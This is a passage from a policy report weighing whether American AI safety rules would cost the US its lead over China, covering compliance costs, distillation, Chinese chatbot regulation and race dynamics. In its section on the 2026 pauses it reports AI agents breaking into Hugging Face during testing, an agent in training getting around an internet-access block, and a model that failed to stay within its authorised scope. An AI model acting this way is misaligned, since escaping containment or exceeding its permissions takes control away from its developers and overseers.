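A slightly older model that a million firms use may do more for an economy than the newest one that few can afford. AISI's long exercise cost about $85 a run with the American models it used for comparison, and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Chan reports that Airbnb relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. By March 2026 Chinese models were processing about 140 trillion tokens a day, according to an official figure in BOFIT, compared with around 100 billion at the start of 2024. But a firm can use a lot of AI without becoming more productive. Recorded Future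 thought in 2025 that widespread adoption would decide who gained most from AI, but couldn't tell which country was ahead on adoption.

Each country has advantages in robotics. The Chinese company Unitree made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and China's suppliers of batteries, sensors and motors help it build them in volume. American companies lead in self-driving cars and in the models that control robots, but Chan thinks they may struggle to manufacture on the same scale. Delaying a language model in California would have little effect on their ability to do so.

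For military use, when the armed forces start using a model matters more than when it is released. Suppose that American models are seven months ahead, but the Pentagon takes 24 months to test and install one while China's armed forces take 12. The Pentagon would be using technology from 24 months ago, while China's forces would be using the equivalent of American technology from 19 months ago. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how slow adoption can cancel the whole lead. Cyberattacks are a partial exception, because an attacker can use a new model almost immediately.

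Qian describes the counterargument that America must keep its lead in the most capable models because China is strong elsewhere. The argument is fair if those models make up for slower adoption or fewer robots, but its proponents need to show that the models do.

### How copying shortens the lead

The most direct way to copy a stronger model is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the stronger one's answers. The Business Times reports that by September 2026 Anthropic had observed nearly 200 million exchanges that it linked to suspected distillation campaigns by Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai and other Chinese developers. Moonshot denied that Kimi K3 owed its performance to distillation and credited changes to the model's design.

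Copying has probably helped Chinese developers a good deal, since they have come so close with so little computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as Z.ai and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, combined. The delay to Z.ai's new model also suggests that copying helps, because one of the people familiar with the company partly blamed better American safeguards against distillation. But Chan told the committee that distillation can improve a model only so much and doesn't fully explain China's progress. Chinese laboratories also publish real innovations, many of which get more out of scarce chips.

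A follower also can't easily take the lead by copying. A developer can't distil a model until it can query that model, and then it has to collect the answers and train and test its own model. This sets a minimum lag for whatever it copies.

For the same reason, delaying an American release by a month may shorten the lead by less than a month. Suppose the lead is seven months and a safety rule delays an American release by one. If Chinese developers work entirely on their own, the lead falls to six months. If they depend entirely on copying released models, their next model also arrives a month late, and the lead stays at seven. In reality, they do some of both. Better safeguards against distillation would make them rely more on their own work, which would lengthen the lead, but each month of American delay would then shorten it by more.

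## What safety rules cost in money and time

Most estimates of a safety rule's burden measure money, paperwork or jobs, but the delay it causes is what matters for the American lead. A $5 million audit might not delay a company at all, while a four-month wait for a free permit could use up more than half of a seven-month lead.

### How to estimate the cost of a rule

Four questions cover both money and time:

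1. Whom does the law cover? A duty on every business that uses AI could reach millions of firms, while a duty on developers of frontier models reaches perhaps a dozen.
2. What staff and testing does it require, beyond what those companies already do? Writing up an existing test is cheap, but designing a new one may not be.
3. Does it hold up only the release of a finished model, or research on the next one too?
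4. Does the delay happen once, or again with every model?

Officials usually answer only the questions about money, with a simple formula:

cost = hours per company × hourly wage × number of companies

Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, gives an example from California's privacy law. The state's economists expected a new risk assessment to take each business 120 hours in the first year, at $56.40 an hour, or $6,768. If a quarter of the 52,326 businesses under the law had to do the assessment, the total would be $89 million. If all of them did, and hired consultants at $148 an hour, the total would be about $929 million. Both totals assume 120 hours per business, so a legislator who sees only the total can't tell how demanding the rule is.

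The same formula gives a tiny total for a rule on frontier developers. Under President Biden, the Commerce Department proposed that companies with very advanced models or computing clusters report to it every quarter. It expected at most 15 companies to spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on this, or about 333 hours each. Three trade groups said this estimate was far too low, and the head of a payments company guessed that the rule could cost a company $570,000 to $815,500 a year.

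Official estimates deserve some of this suspicion. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 200 estimates of the money and time spent on paperwork. It found one that was as much as $270 million too low and another that was more than 12 million hours too high.

### What frontier developers would pay

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mainly require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The California Legislature's fiscal analysis of SB 53 covers the state's own costs, such as enforcing whistleblower protections, so it helps little in estimating what developers pay. The law's thresholds are more useful. Most duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). *SB 53 FAQs* puts the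 cost of one such training run in the high tens of millions of dollars.

In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) asked several language models how long a frontier developer would need to comply with the RAISE Act. They estimated 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and 280 to 1,600 in each later year. At $200 an hour, the first year would cost $214,000 to $562,000, or at most about 0.1 percent of $500 million in revenue. Estimates from language models are weak evidence, and they varied widely when Rinehart used the same method on the federal reporting rule, from 280 to 1,140 hours. New York has also since amended the act. But Rinehart opposes the act, and even his highest figure is less than a year's work for one and a half full-time employees.

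The European Union's AI Act has separate duties for general-purpose models. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated what the European Parliament's draft of those duties would cost, as the strictest version then under negotiation. For a model trained with 10²⁴ calculations, it assumed:

- €362,500 for five extra staff to test the model for three months, at San Francisco salaries
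- €101,162 for outside evaluation
- €360,000 for technical documents and quality management

Compliance would cost about €824,000, or 1.34 percent of the total investment. For a model a hundred times larger, compliance would cost €1.4 million, but the investment would approach €2 billion, so the share would fall to 0.07 percent.

The Future Society wanted stricter rules, and it made the percentages look smaller by counting the full price of the chips toward a single model, although a developer can use them for several. It estimated that compliance for GPT-4 would cost 0.22 percent of a €457 million investment. If the hardware served five models equally, GPT-4's share of the investment would be about €126 million and compliance would cost 0.8 percent of that, which is still a small burden.

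The Future Society also assumed that internal testing would take longer for bigger models, up to 5.3 months for the largest. A developer that tests during training may lose no time, but one that has to finish training before starting the longest tests, and can't release the model until they are done, loses three quarters of a seven-month lead, even though the testing costs 0.07 percent of its investment. Legislators should therefore consider when testing has to take place before they consider its cost.

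Outside audits are more expensive. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) estimates prices, "with very high uncertainty", for several levels of scrutiny. The lowest level, which it recommends as a minimum for all frontier AI, might cost $300,000 to $600,000 and take several weeks to a few months. The next might cost $1 million or more. The highest two, in which auditors have continuous access to the company's systems, could cost several million dollars a year.

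| Duty | Estimated cost | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly federal reports (Commerce Department) | 333 hours, about $67,000 a year | 0.01% of $500 million in revenue |
| RAISE Act, text of June 2025 (Rinehart) | $214,000–562,000 in the first year | 0.04–0.11% of $500 million in revenue |
| European Parliament's draft duties (The Future Society) | €0.8–1.4 million per model | 0.07–1.34% of investment in the model |
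| Outside audit (*Frontier AI Auditing*) | $300,000 to several million | 0.06% to about 1% of $500 million in revenue |

The dollar figures for the first two rows are calculated at $200 an hour. If 15 companies each spent $5 million a year on staff, tests and audits combined, the total would be $75 million. That is less than a hundredth of 1 percent of what the large American technology companies expected to spend on equipment and buildings in 2026, and too little to decide the AI race with China.

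### The figures that opponents cite

Fortune's *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) gives a much larger number in an argument about American state laws, saying that compliance adds 17 percent to the cost of AI systems. The App Association (2025), which represents small software companies, puts the figure at 17.22 percent of the cost of building a system "subject to regulation" and attributes it to a study for the EU. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) identifies the study as Laurer and colleagues (2021) and reports its result as "up to" 17 percent for the EU AI Act. Fortune therefore presents an upper estimate for regulated systems in the EU as the typical cost of AI regulation in America.

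The study also came out two years before the European Parliament drafted its duties for general-purpose models. For a €2 billion model, 17 percent would be about €340 million, enough to employ about 800 safety testers for a year at the highest pay in the Future Society's estimate. No frontier law discussed here requires anything close to that. The percentage is more plausible for a small company, because many compliance costs are fixed. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* cites an estimate of up to €400,000 for some types of AI system under the EU act, which would be a fifth of a €2 million budget.

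The US Chamber of Commerce makes the strongest case on behalf of small firms. Crenshaw and Richards (2025), writing for the Chamber, put the cost of California's privacy, cybersecurity and algorithm rules at nearly $16,000 a year for a small business. They also report that a third of small-business owners would use AI less if they faced rules like those in Colorado and California. Using an economic model, they estimate that a nationwide version of Colorado's 2024 AI law could reduce employment by up to 713,000 jobs and GDP by $53.7 billion by 2030.

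Colorado's law was mainly about discrimination by automated systems, so these figures aren't evidence about SB 53 or the RAISE Act. The highest job figure also depends on a projection that the law would lower productivity by 1 percent. When the Chamber modelled only slower AI investment by small businesses, it got 92,000 jobs. Colorado has since replaced the law with a narrower one, according to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026). But when a coffee shop gives up a useful program because of paperwork, that is a real loss, and if many businesses do so, America falls behind in using AI, even without any delay to frontier models.

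Broad laws can be expensive overall without requiring more of each company. AEI's *The hidden price tag of California's AI oversight bill* used language models to estimate that another bill, AB 1018, would cost a firm $2 million to $6 million over ten years. The average of $200,000 to $600,000 a year is close to Rinehart's estimate for the first year of the RAISE Act. The estimated total for the whole economy runs from billions to low trillions of dollars because AB 1018 was worded so broadly that the state water board feared it would cover Excel workbooks.

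Start-up groups object to the frontier laws too. Policy experts at Engine, an advocacy group for entrepreneurs, told S&P Global that the RAISE Act would make it harder for start-ups to build AI products. Mowshowitz (2025), who supports the act, replies in *RTFB the RAISE Act*, a clause-by-clause reading of the version the legislature passed, that it would affect none of New York's 9,000 AI start-ups. Under that version, the main duties applied only to developers that had spent $100 million on training compute. The reply is convincing on direct costs, but the act might still hurt a start-up indirectly if its supplier raised prices or withdrew a model from New York.

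### Fifty sets of rules

The cost of differing state laws depends on how much work a company can reuse. Suppose writing a safety plan takes 2,000 hours and adapting it to each additional state takes 200. Complying in ten states would take 3,800 hours, or $760,000 at $200 an hour. If every state required an entirely new plan, the company would need 20,000 hours and $4 million. Contradictory laws would be worse, because a company could not obey both.

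Fortune reports that the maker of a hiring tool has to keep records for four years in California, assess impacts in Colorado and pay for an independent bias audit in New York City, with different definitions in each place. Frontier laws have become more alike. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that New York rewrote its act to resemble SB 53 and delayed enforcement until January 2027. Mondaq's *Congress And State Lawmakers Are Racing To Keep Up With AI* (2026) counts more than 1,500 state AI bills in 2026, but that total is a poor measure of the burden on frontier developers because it includes bills on chatbots, mental health and automated decisions about people.

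In the largest industry claim, the trade group CCIA estimates that federal preemption of state AI laws would bring the Treasury $561 billion in extra revenue from 2026 to 2035. CFO Dive reports a further $39 billion in procurement savings over the same period. If the Treasury collects about 17 cents of each dollar of GDP, the extra revenue implies $3.3 trillion of additional output. That is about six times the total loss if the economy lost the Chamber's $53.7 billion every year for ten years. CCIA, which lobbies for Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, expects preemption to let AI raise productivity. Legislators should ask what share of AI's gains CCIA thinks state laws would prevent, because the estimate depends on it.

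IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk* reports that the AI Alliance, whose members include IBM, Meta and Oracle, warned that reporting under the RAISE Act would distract developers from existing safety work. This could happen if the same few experts had to investigate an incident and report it to the authorities. But according to Mowshowitz, the bill gave a developer 72 hours to send the date, the reason the event qualified and a "short and plain" description. Lawyers may take longer to decide whether an event qualifies than to write the report.

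The act's sponsors gave another answer in *Europe's New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary* (Gounardes and Bores, 2025), pointing out that Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of other developers had voluntarily signed the EU's code of practice. That is good evidence that companies can manage similar duties, and they can reuse some of their work for Europe in New York. But it doesn't show that the duties are free, since a company might accept a considerable cost to keep its European customers.

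### From a slowdown to a shorter lead

Suppose that America leads by seven months and both countries advance at the same speed. A rule then slows American developers, while Chinese developers continue as before. The remaining lead, measured in months of progress at the original speed, is:

lead left = 7 − slowdown × months elapsed

A 2 percent slowdown shortens the American lead by 0.24 months a year, or about a week. American developers would have to slow down by about 29 percent (7 ÷ 24) to lose the whole seven-month lead in two years. The estimates of the lead in 2026 ranged from four to nine months, which would put the required slowdown between 17 and 38 percent.

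What the rule holds up can matter more than how long it takes:

| Effect of the rule | Lead after one year | Lead after two years |
|---|---|---|
| All development slows by 2% | 6.8 months | 6.5 months |
| Every release waits one month, but research continues | 6 months | 6 months |
| All research stops for one month, twice a year | 5 months | 3 months |
| All development slows by 29% | 3.5 months | None |

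In the second row, the delays don't accumulate. Each model comes out a month late, but the developer works on its successor during the review, so the next one is also only a month late. If the developer has to wait for approval before it starts the next model, it loses another month each time. A one-month review could therefore delay the developer by one month in total or by two months a year, depending on whether the law includes a clause requiring that wait.

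Compliance spending can also slow research by taking money from it. If progress fell in proportion to the money lost, the Future Society's range of 0.07 to 1.34 percent would shorten the lead by between six hours and five days a year. If the slowdown really were 17 percent, the lead would shrink by about two months a year and be gone in under three and a half years, so a legislator has good reason to check where the 17 percent figure came from.

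The calculation assumes that the rule doesn't affect how fast Chinese developers progress, and that they don't depend on copying American models. Any copying would reduce the loss. The calculation also assumes that a delay doesn't grow over time. If AI systems came to do most AI research, a week lost early could grow into a longer delay, and the loss from a 2 percent slowdown would be larger than calculated.

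### The pauses of 2026

In 2026, two American developers stopped parts of their own work on safety grounds. OpenAI's pause followed an incident in July, when agents it was testing broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. In this stage of training, a model earns rewards for good results. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that the pause applied to training aimed at deployment. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) adds that the company's largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September.

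If all American developers had stopped for those two weeks, the United States would have lost about 7 percent of a seven-month lead. The actual loss was probably much smaller, because OpenAI stopped only part of its training and its American competitors kept working.

Anthropic's pause was also selective. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), the company wrote that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. It still released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, but that model may have finished the affected training before the pause, in which case any delay would appear in a later model.

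OpenAI's second pause went much further. In September an agent in training got around a block on internet access. OpenAI then said it would stop all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. This resembles the third row of the table because research stops along with release, so the company loses a month of progress for every month the pause lasts.

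Around the same time, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. A law requiring the same tests would have added little or nothing to the delay.

A legal duty to pause could cost more than these pauses. A company that pauses by choice decides which work to stop and when to resume, while a law may require it to stop work it considers safe and wait for an official's approval. A nationwide halt would also stop every American developer at once, whereas Anthropic or Google can keep advancing American AI when only OpenAI pauses.

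A legal duty could also cause less delay than the companies' pauses did. The companies stopped in response to incidents, with little time to prepare, whereas a developer that knows a year ahead which tests the law requires can run them alongside training. Rules may also prevent some of the pauses. A rule that slowed development by 2 percent would add about 15 days over two years, and preventing one complete two-week halt in that period would offset almost all of that delay. Nobody yet knows how many such halts a given rule would prevent.

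### Evidence from other regulated industries

Economists have studied the effect of regulation on innovation mostly in environmental policy. Abiri draws on this work to argue that good rules needn't slow AI. In 1995, Porter and van der Linde proposed that a well-designed environmental rule can lead companies to innovations that save them part of the cost of compliance, or even more than the full cost. For example, a company that has to cut its waste may find that it was throwing away something it could sell.

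An AI developer might benefit in the same way from security tests that find flaws before customers do. A duty to publish a document is less likely to help, since it doesn't make anyone redesign the product. The idea therefore supports rules that set a goal and let developers choose how to reach it more than it supports regulation in general.

In a 2017 review of the evidence, Dechezleprêtre and Sato concluded that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness and can encourage innovation in cleaner technology. This weakens the claim that regulated companies quickly lose out to foreign competitors. But cleaner technology is what the rules were meant to produce. The equivalent in AI would be better safety methods, which a government may want but which don't necessarily make models more capable. A small delay in AI, where the lead is seven months, may also be more urgent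 than a small loss of competitiveness for a steel mill.

Bradford's *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024) is closer to the subject because it deals with technology companies. Bradford argues that Europe trails America mainly because of its fragmented capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and inflexible labour markets. The argument is a strong reply to politicians such as Senator Cruz, who blame European regulation for the gap. But it doesn't show that regulation is harmless, and Bradford accepts that digital rules impose compliance costs, especially on smaller firms.

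Research on the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, has found such harm. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) compared European and American technology start-ups before and after the law took effect in May 2018, and found that investment in the European companies fell relative to the American ones. If some investors moved their money to America, the comparison exaggerates the fall in Europe, but a country worried about a foreign competitor would still count that money as a loss. The finding applies best to broad state laws on the use of AI, which can also reach young companies, and poorly to SB 53, because a start-up that needs venture capital to survive rarely has $500 million in revenue.

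Abiri cites research finding that the Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised US banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year. In a survey of small banks, 90 percent reported higher compliance costs, and many stopped offering some mortgages or credit lines. Frontier AI laws avoid much of this burden by exempting small companies, but they could come to resemble Dodd-Frank if legislators kept adding duties or lowered the thresholds.

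British financial regulators had more success with a "sandbox", in which a start-up tests a new product under supervision. Abiri reports that the sandbox cut the average time to authorisation by 40 percent and that participating firms raised 15 percent more funding. Some of the extra funding may reflect the regulator's choice of promising firms. The faster authorisation is more relevant to AI, especially to licensing or mandatory tests before release, because developers lose time whenever they wait for an official to answer.

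## Whether China regulates its own developers and whether it is racing

China's rules on public chatbots took effect in August 2023, two months before Biden signed his AI order, and they demanded more of a developer before launch. The Chinese rules deal mostly with what a chatbot may say, while Biden's order dealt mainly with dangerous capabilities. When David Sacks defended the order's repeal, he thought it obvious that China would not impose similar rules on its own companies. He was nearly right about rules on dangerous capabilities, though wrong about regulation in general.

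People who make the competition argument often also assume that the Chinese government wants to be the first to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). This needs separate evidence, because a government can censor chatbots strictly and still race, or leave developers alone and have no interest in superintelligence.

### What a developer must do before launch

Jernite, Chen and colleagues, in *China's AI Policies*, a survey of developments up to May 2026, describe a system that rests on three regulations from 2022 and 2023. It covers services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, including chatbots and search engines. A company that wants to offer a new chatbot to the Chinese public deals mainly with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The steps are roughly these:

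1. The company registers its algorithm with the CAC. It reports the model's size and architecture and explains how the model retrieves information and generates answers.
2. It documents its training data: the sources, proof that it may use them, how it filtered out illegal or harmful material, and the ratio of domestic to foreign data.
3. It carries out a security self-assessment, testing the model on sensitive prompts to check that the answers conform to "Socialist Core Values" and do not threaten national security or social stability.
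4. Once the service is on the CAC's public register, the company displays its filing number and discloses the basic principles of the algorithm.
5. Since September 2025 it must also label what the model generates, both visibly and in the file's hidden data.

*Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service* (2024), a technical document from a national standards committee, sets numerical thresholds for the self-assessment. The company needs at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks, and at least 90 percent of the sampled answers must be acceptable. It also needs 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of those it is asked. The company needs another 500 questions that the model should answer, on subjects such as Chinese history and politics. The model may refuse no more than 5 percent of these, so a chatbot that refuses everything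 would fail.

The CAC had registered 302 generative AI services by January 2025, according to Recorded Future. A company has to complete this procedure, which China calls a filing, before launch, so it works much like a licence. SB 53 and the RAISE Act give no American official a comparable say over the launch of a chatbot.

Further rules took effect on 15 July 2026 for services that imitate a human personality, such as AI companions. The CAC's draft of December 2025 would have required providers to remind users to take a break after two hours, and to have a member of staff take over if a user threatened suicide. As the rules approached, ByteDance and Alibaba, two of China's richest developers, planned to disable humanlike custom agents (South China Morning Post, *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom*, 2026).

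### Political control and protection against accidents

Most of the 31 risks concern content. They include threats to the state, discrimination, breaches of business ethics and violations of privacy. A chatbot can pass checks for all of these and still help a skilled user break into a computer network. Some of the Chinese rules do protect the public, since labels make fraud harder and the rules on AI companions protect vulnerable users. But they barely address the risk of a model escaping its developer's control.

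Chinese officials know about that danger. Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026) quotes the CAC's AI Safety Governance Framework, which warned in 2025 that AI might make "sudden, unexpected leaps in intelligence", replicate itself and compete with humanity for control. The 2026 update adds that AI is increasingly able to deceive. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping said that AI should always remain under human control. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that in November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival. The China analyst Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. But *Qiushi* did not call for a slowdown, and some readers may take the article as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

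| Measure | Main concern | Binding? | Does it cover a model that the developer only uses internally? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing and self-assessment (2023) | Political and illegal content, training data | Yes | No |
| Labelling (2025) | Passing off AI content as real | Yes | No |
| Human-like services (2026) | Dependence and harm to users | Yes | No |
| AI Safety Governance Framework (updated yearly) | Many risks, including loss of control | No | As advice only |

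The last column matters most for frontier developers. The 2023 measures exempt a company that develops a model without offering it to the public, so the filing requirement doesn't cover a model that is still being trained or tested. A rule like China's would not have applied to OpenAI's agents, which were being tested when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The filing requirement also does little about a model once someone abroad has downloaded it and removed its safeguards.

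In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told Congress that the US government's testing centre and others had found Chinese models behind American ones in basic safety features, such as resistance to jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). California's SB 53, which requires safety plans and incident reports, probably requires more of frontier developers on catastrophic risk than China's binding rules do, although China requires far more of companies before they may launch a product.

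### Whether the rules slow Chinese companies

Recorded Future judged in 2025 that regulation probably hampers Chinese AI and lengthens development, but only for companies that want to release a product to the public. It thought frontier research was unlikely to suffer. If so, the filing delays releases but not research, and the delays don't accumulate. The burden falls mostly on the product, because engineers have to train the model to avoid forbidden subjects without making it useless, and the launch date depends partly on officials.

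Others emphasise how readily Beijing adjusts its rules to suit industry. The first draft of the generative AI measures, in April 2023, would have required generated content to be true and accurate, which no developer could guarantee. The final version, three months later, instead required effective measures to improve accuracy, and it added the exemption for unreleased models. Jernite and colleagues describe the same tendency in data law. In 2024 regulators raised one threshold, below which companies are exempt from the rules on sending personal data abroad, from 10,000 people to 100,000. They also exempted foreign data that a company brings into China only to process and send out again, which should attract customers to Chinese data centres. The state has also let companies use public institutions' datasets commercially.

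The two views are compatible. Beijing has relaxed rules that hindered industry and kept the ones that protect the Party's control over information. It still restricts some commercial conduct, too. A 2025 revision of competition law forbids companies from training products on data scraped from other firms' platforms.

The number of Chinese developers suggests that the regulatory burden is bearable. As of September 2026, Jernite and colleagues count twelve Chinese organisations that have trained a model with at least 500 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training), against six in the United States. The burden could still be heavy, because nobody can count the companies that gave up or never started. The American lead doesn't settle the question, since Chinese developers are also short of chips and capital, and no study cited here separates the delay due to regulation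 from the delay due to those shortages.

### What Beijing funds and what developers want

Budgets are a better guide than speeches to what a government wants. Under China's new planning law, central funds go first to the major tasks named in the Five-Year Plan, which mentions general AI in only half a sentence. According to Chan, the "AI Plus" programme is meant to bring AI into manufacturing, health care, drug discovery, education and government services, and robotics is a priority both in the plan and for the national venture fund. Local governments have helped set up laboratories where people operate robots by hand to produce training data. In *Inside China's mind on AI*, VandeHei (2026) describes Chinese officials as focused on wide domestic use that they can "monitor and steer".

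Chan compares China's effort to build a self-sufficient chip industry to the Manhattan Project. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission had used the same comparison for a race to AGI. Chinese spending on chips is harder to interpret than spending on robots, because a country needs advanced chips both to run millions of cheap chatbots and to train one superhuman system.

Several Chinese developers have much larger ambitions than the state's plans suggest. Amadori and colleagues cite a report that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, declared AGI the company's primary objective in 2025. AI SnackBytes' *While US Is Chasing AGI, China is Building ASI (aka AI Plus)* quotes him as saying that AGI is "not the endpoint" and that AI will go on to surpass human intelligence and improve itself. DeepSeek also talks about reaching AGI. jacquesthibs reports that by November 2026 Zhipu wanted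 its next model to be "fully self-training" and Tencent's chief AI scientist had called self-improving AI "a very plain idea". His impression is that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence, though Wu's speech is an exception.

CSET's *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025) notes that Alibaba's statements challenge the common belief that China cares only about practical applications. The statements are weaker evidence about the government, because Chinese companies work under pressure from the party-state without being fully under its control, as Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* points out. Alibaba also sells cloud computing, and promising superintelligence may help it do so. It plans to invest just over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, which is small for its ambition when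 Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion in 2025.

The aims of both the developers and the government matter to the competition argument, because the developers train the models and the government can give or deny them money, electricity and chips. In 2026 the most ambitious developers had the government's general support, but the public record doesn't show that it backed them in a sprint to superintelligence.

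### Whose race it is

Rendall and colleagues write that China is not obviously talking or behaving, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who argues that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of these actors probably believe the story, and others may exaggerate the threat on purpose. Rendall and colleagues also cite the technology analyst Paul Triolo, whose 2025 essay *A Costly Illusion of Control* predicts many losers and no winners.

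American companies helped spread the story. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how Palantir and Scale AI cited China when they pressed for a larger Pentagon AI budget, and then won lucrative contracts. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. If he meant all spending, the estimates for 2025 show the reverse. He may have meant only government spending, but he did not specify.

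Recorded Future compares American fears about Chinese AI to the "missile gap" of the Cold War, when American leaders overestimated the Soviet arsenal until they got reliable satellite data in 1961. President Johnson later admitted that "we were harboring fears we didn't need to harbor". The comparison has a limit, because the Soviet Union was a real rival with missiles, and American leaders were wrong about how many it had.

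Recorded Future thinks that both governments almost certainly see leadership in AGI as critical to their security. In MyJoyOnline's *AI superpower ambitions take centre stage as Trump and Xi meet*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German research centre, says China "very much sees it as a race" and regards AI as a "power maximiser". In September 2026 China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called AI the main battleground of the rivalry with the United States, according to Mint. Americans were then debating whether to slow AI development, but Mint found that the people who build and regulate China's leading models had no intention of doing so.

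Much of the disagreement comes from the word "race". Arcesati and Chen mean a contest for power through AI, and there is strong evidence that China is in one. Ó hÉigeartaigh denies that there is a contest to reach superintelligence first, and there is little evidence of one. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told MyJoyOnline that AI "isn't the moon landing", because China could gain great influence by making capable AI cheap and available everywhere. A short delay at the frontier matters much less in that contest than in a race to superintelligence.

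Chinese opinion is divided too. In an interview in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences argues that safety should come first. The headline recommends going slowly, though the newspaper adds that the views are not necessarily its own. The translator's introduction to *China's AI Strategy*, an essay by the Chinese scholar Di Dongsheng, contrasts America's "messianic pursuit" of superintelligence with Beijing's more practical approach, but calls Xi's faith in AI as a cure for the country's problems no less messianic.

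China may also start such a race later. Rendall and colleagues warn that it could feel compelled to join one if it believed America was already racing. American officials who announce a race may therefore help cause it. A breakthrough in self-improving AI could have the same effect by persuading Chinese leaders that being a few months behind had become dangerous.

### What would settle the question

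Rendall and colleagues offer a test of whether the two countries are racing when they observe that neither has yet adopted the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. People who believe that China is racing seldom say what would change their minds. The table lists evidence that should change the minds of those who believe it and those who doubt it.

| Possible evidence | What it would suggest | Situation in 2026 |
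|---|---|---|
| Chinese developers stop publishing their best models | A secret sprint | All twelve developers of the largest models had published at least one |
| Beijing gives scarce chips and money to one or two laboratories seeking superintelligence | A state-led race | Support went through many funds, to many companies |
| National plans make superintelligence a goal with a date | A state-led race | The dated targets concerned adoption and the size of the industry |
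| Beijing limits the training of its own most capable models | Restraint | Officials had warned of the dangers but announced no such limit |

The first row is less reassuring than it looks. A company that is behind gains customers and outside help by giving models away, and it might stop once it has a model that rivals want to copy. Public evidence also can't rule out a secret programme, although one large enough to matter would have to take chips from companies that already have too few.

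The last row is evidence against the sceptics' view. China has not accepted any slowdown for safety, and when Xi called for human control, he also attacked countries that overstretch "national security" in AI, a reference to American export controls. A legislator can reasonably conclude that China wants to catch up and to lead in using AI, that some of its companies want AGI, and that nobody has shown that the government is staking its resources on superintelligence.

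### From Chinese rules to American ones

China subsidises its AI companies and regulates them at the same time, so state support and binding rules can coexist. This answers the claim that a rival's subsidies leave no room for rules, but it doesn't show that American rules would impose only a small burden.

Chinese and American rules differ too much for China's experience to show what regulation would cost American companies. An American company would not have to train its chatbot to respect the Communist Party, which removes one large cost. But China has not tried the duties that American safety bills concentrate on, such as outside audits of a developer's precautions against catastrophe, so it offers little evidence of what those duties cost. Chinese regulators can also relax a rule quickly when it hurts a favoured industry, and national law overrides local law. An American company may have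 to satisfy several states and wait for the courts, but it can also challenge officials in those courts, which makes planning somewhat easier.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that limits on computing power or on automated research would use up part of the American lead, but probably not all of it. It also argues that American laboratories would lose money, though not all of it would go to Chinese ones. Such limits would deliberately slow development and are far stricter than a duty to report incidents, so these estimated effects are at the upper end of what a safety rule might cause.

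In December 2026, Chinese policy experts expected an American AI slowdown to hold back Chinese companies too, according to the Hindustan Times' *China fears being caught in the crossfire of American politics*. They thought American politicians who restrained developers at home would also cut China's access to chips, to avoid the charge of handing it a victory. If they are right, the restraint on Chinese developers would come from Washington's export controls rather than Beijing's own rules.

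## What a race does to safety

In the competition argument, the time a safety rule takes is a loss to the country that passes it. But competition also affects safety, because a developer that fears being overtaken can drop precautions to gain time, and its rivals can respond by dropping theirs. All of them may end up taking risks that none would have taken alone. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, can show when this happens and what a country should do about it.

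### How rivals bid safety down

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score in the race is:

score = c − s

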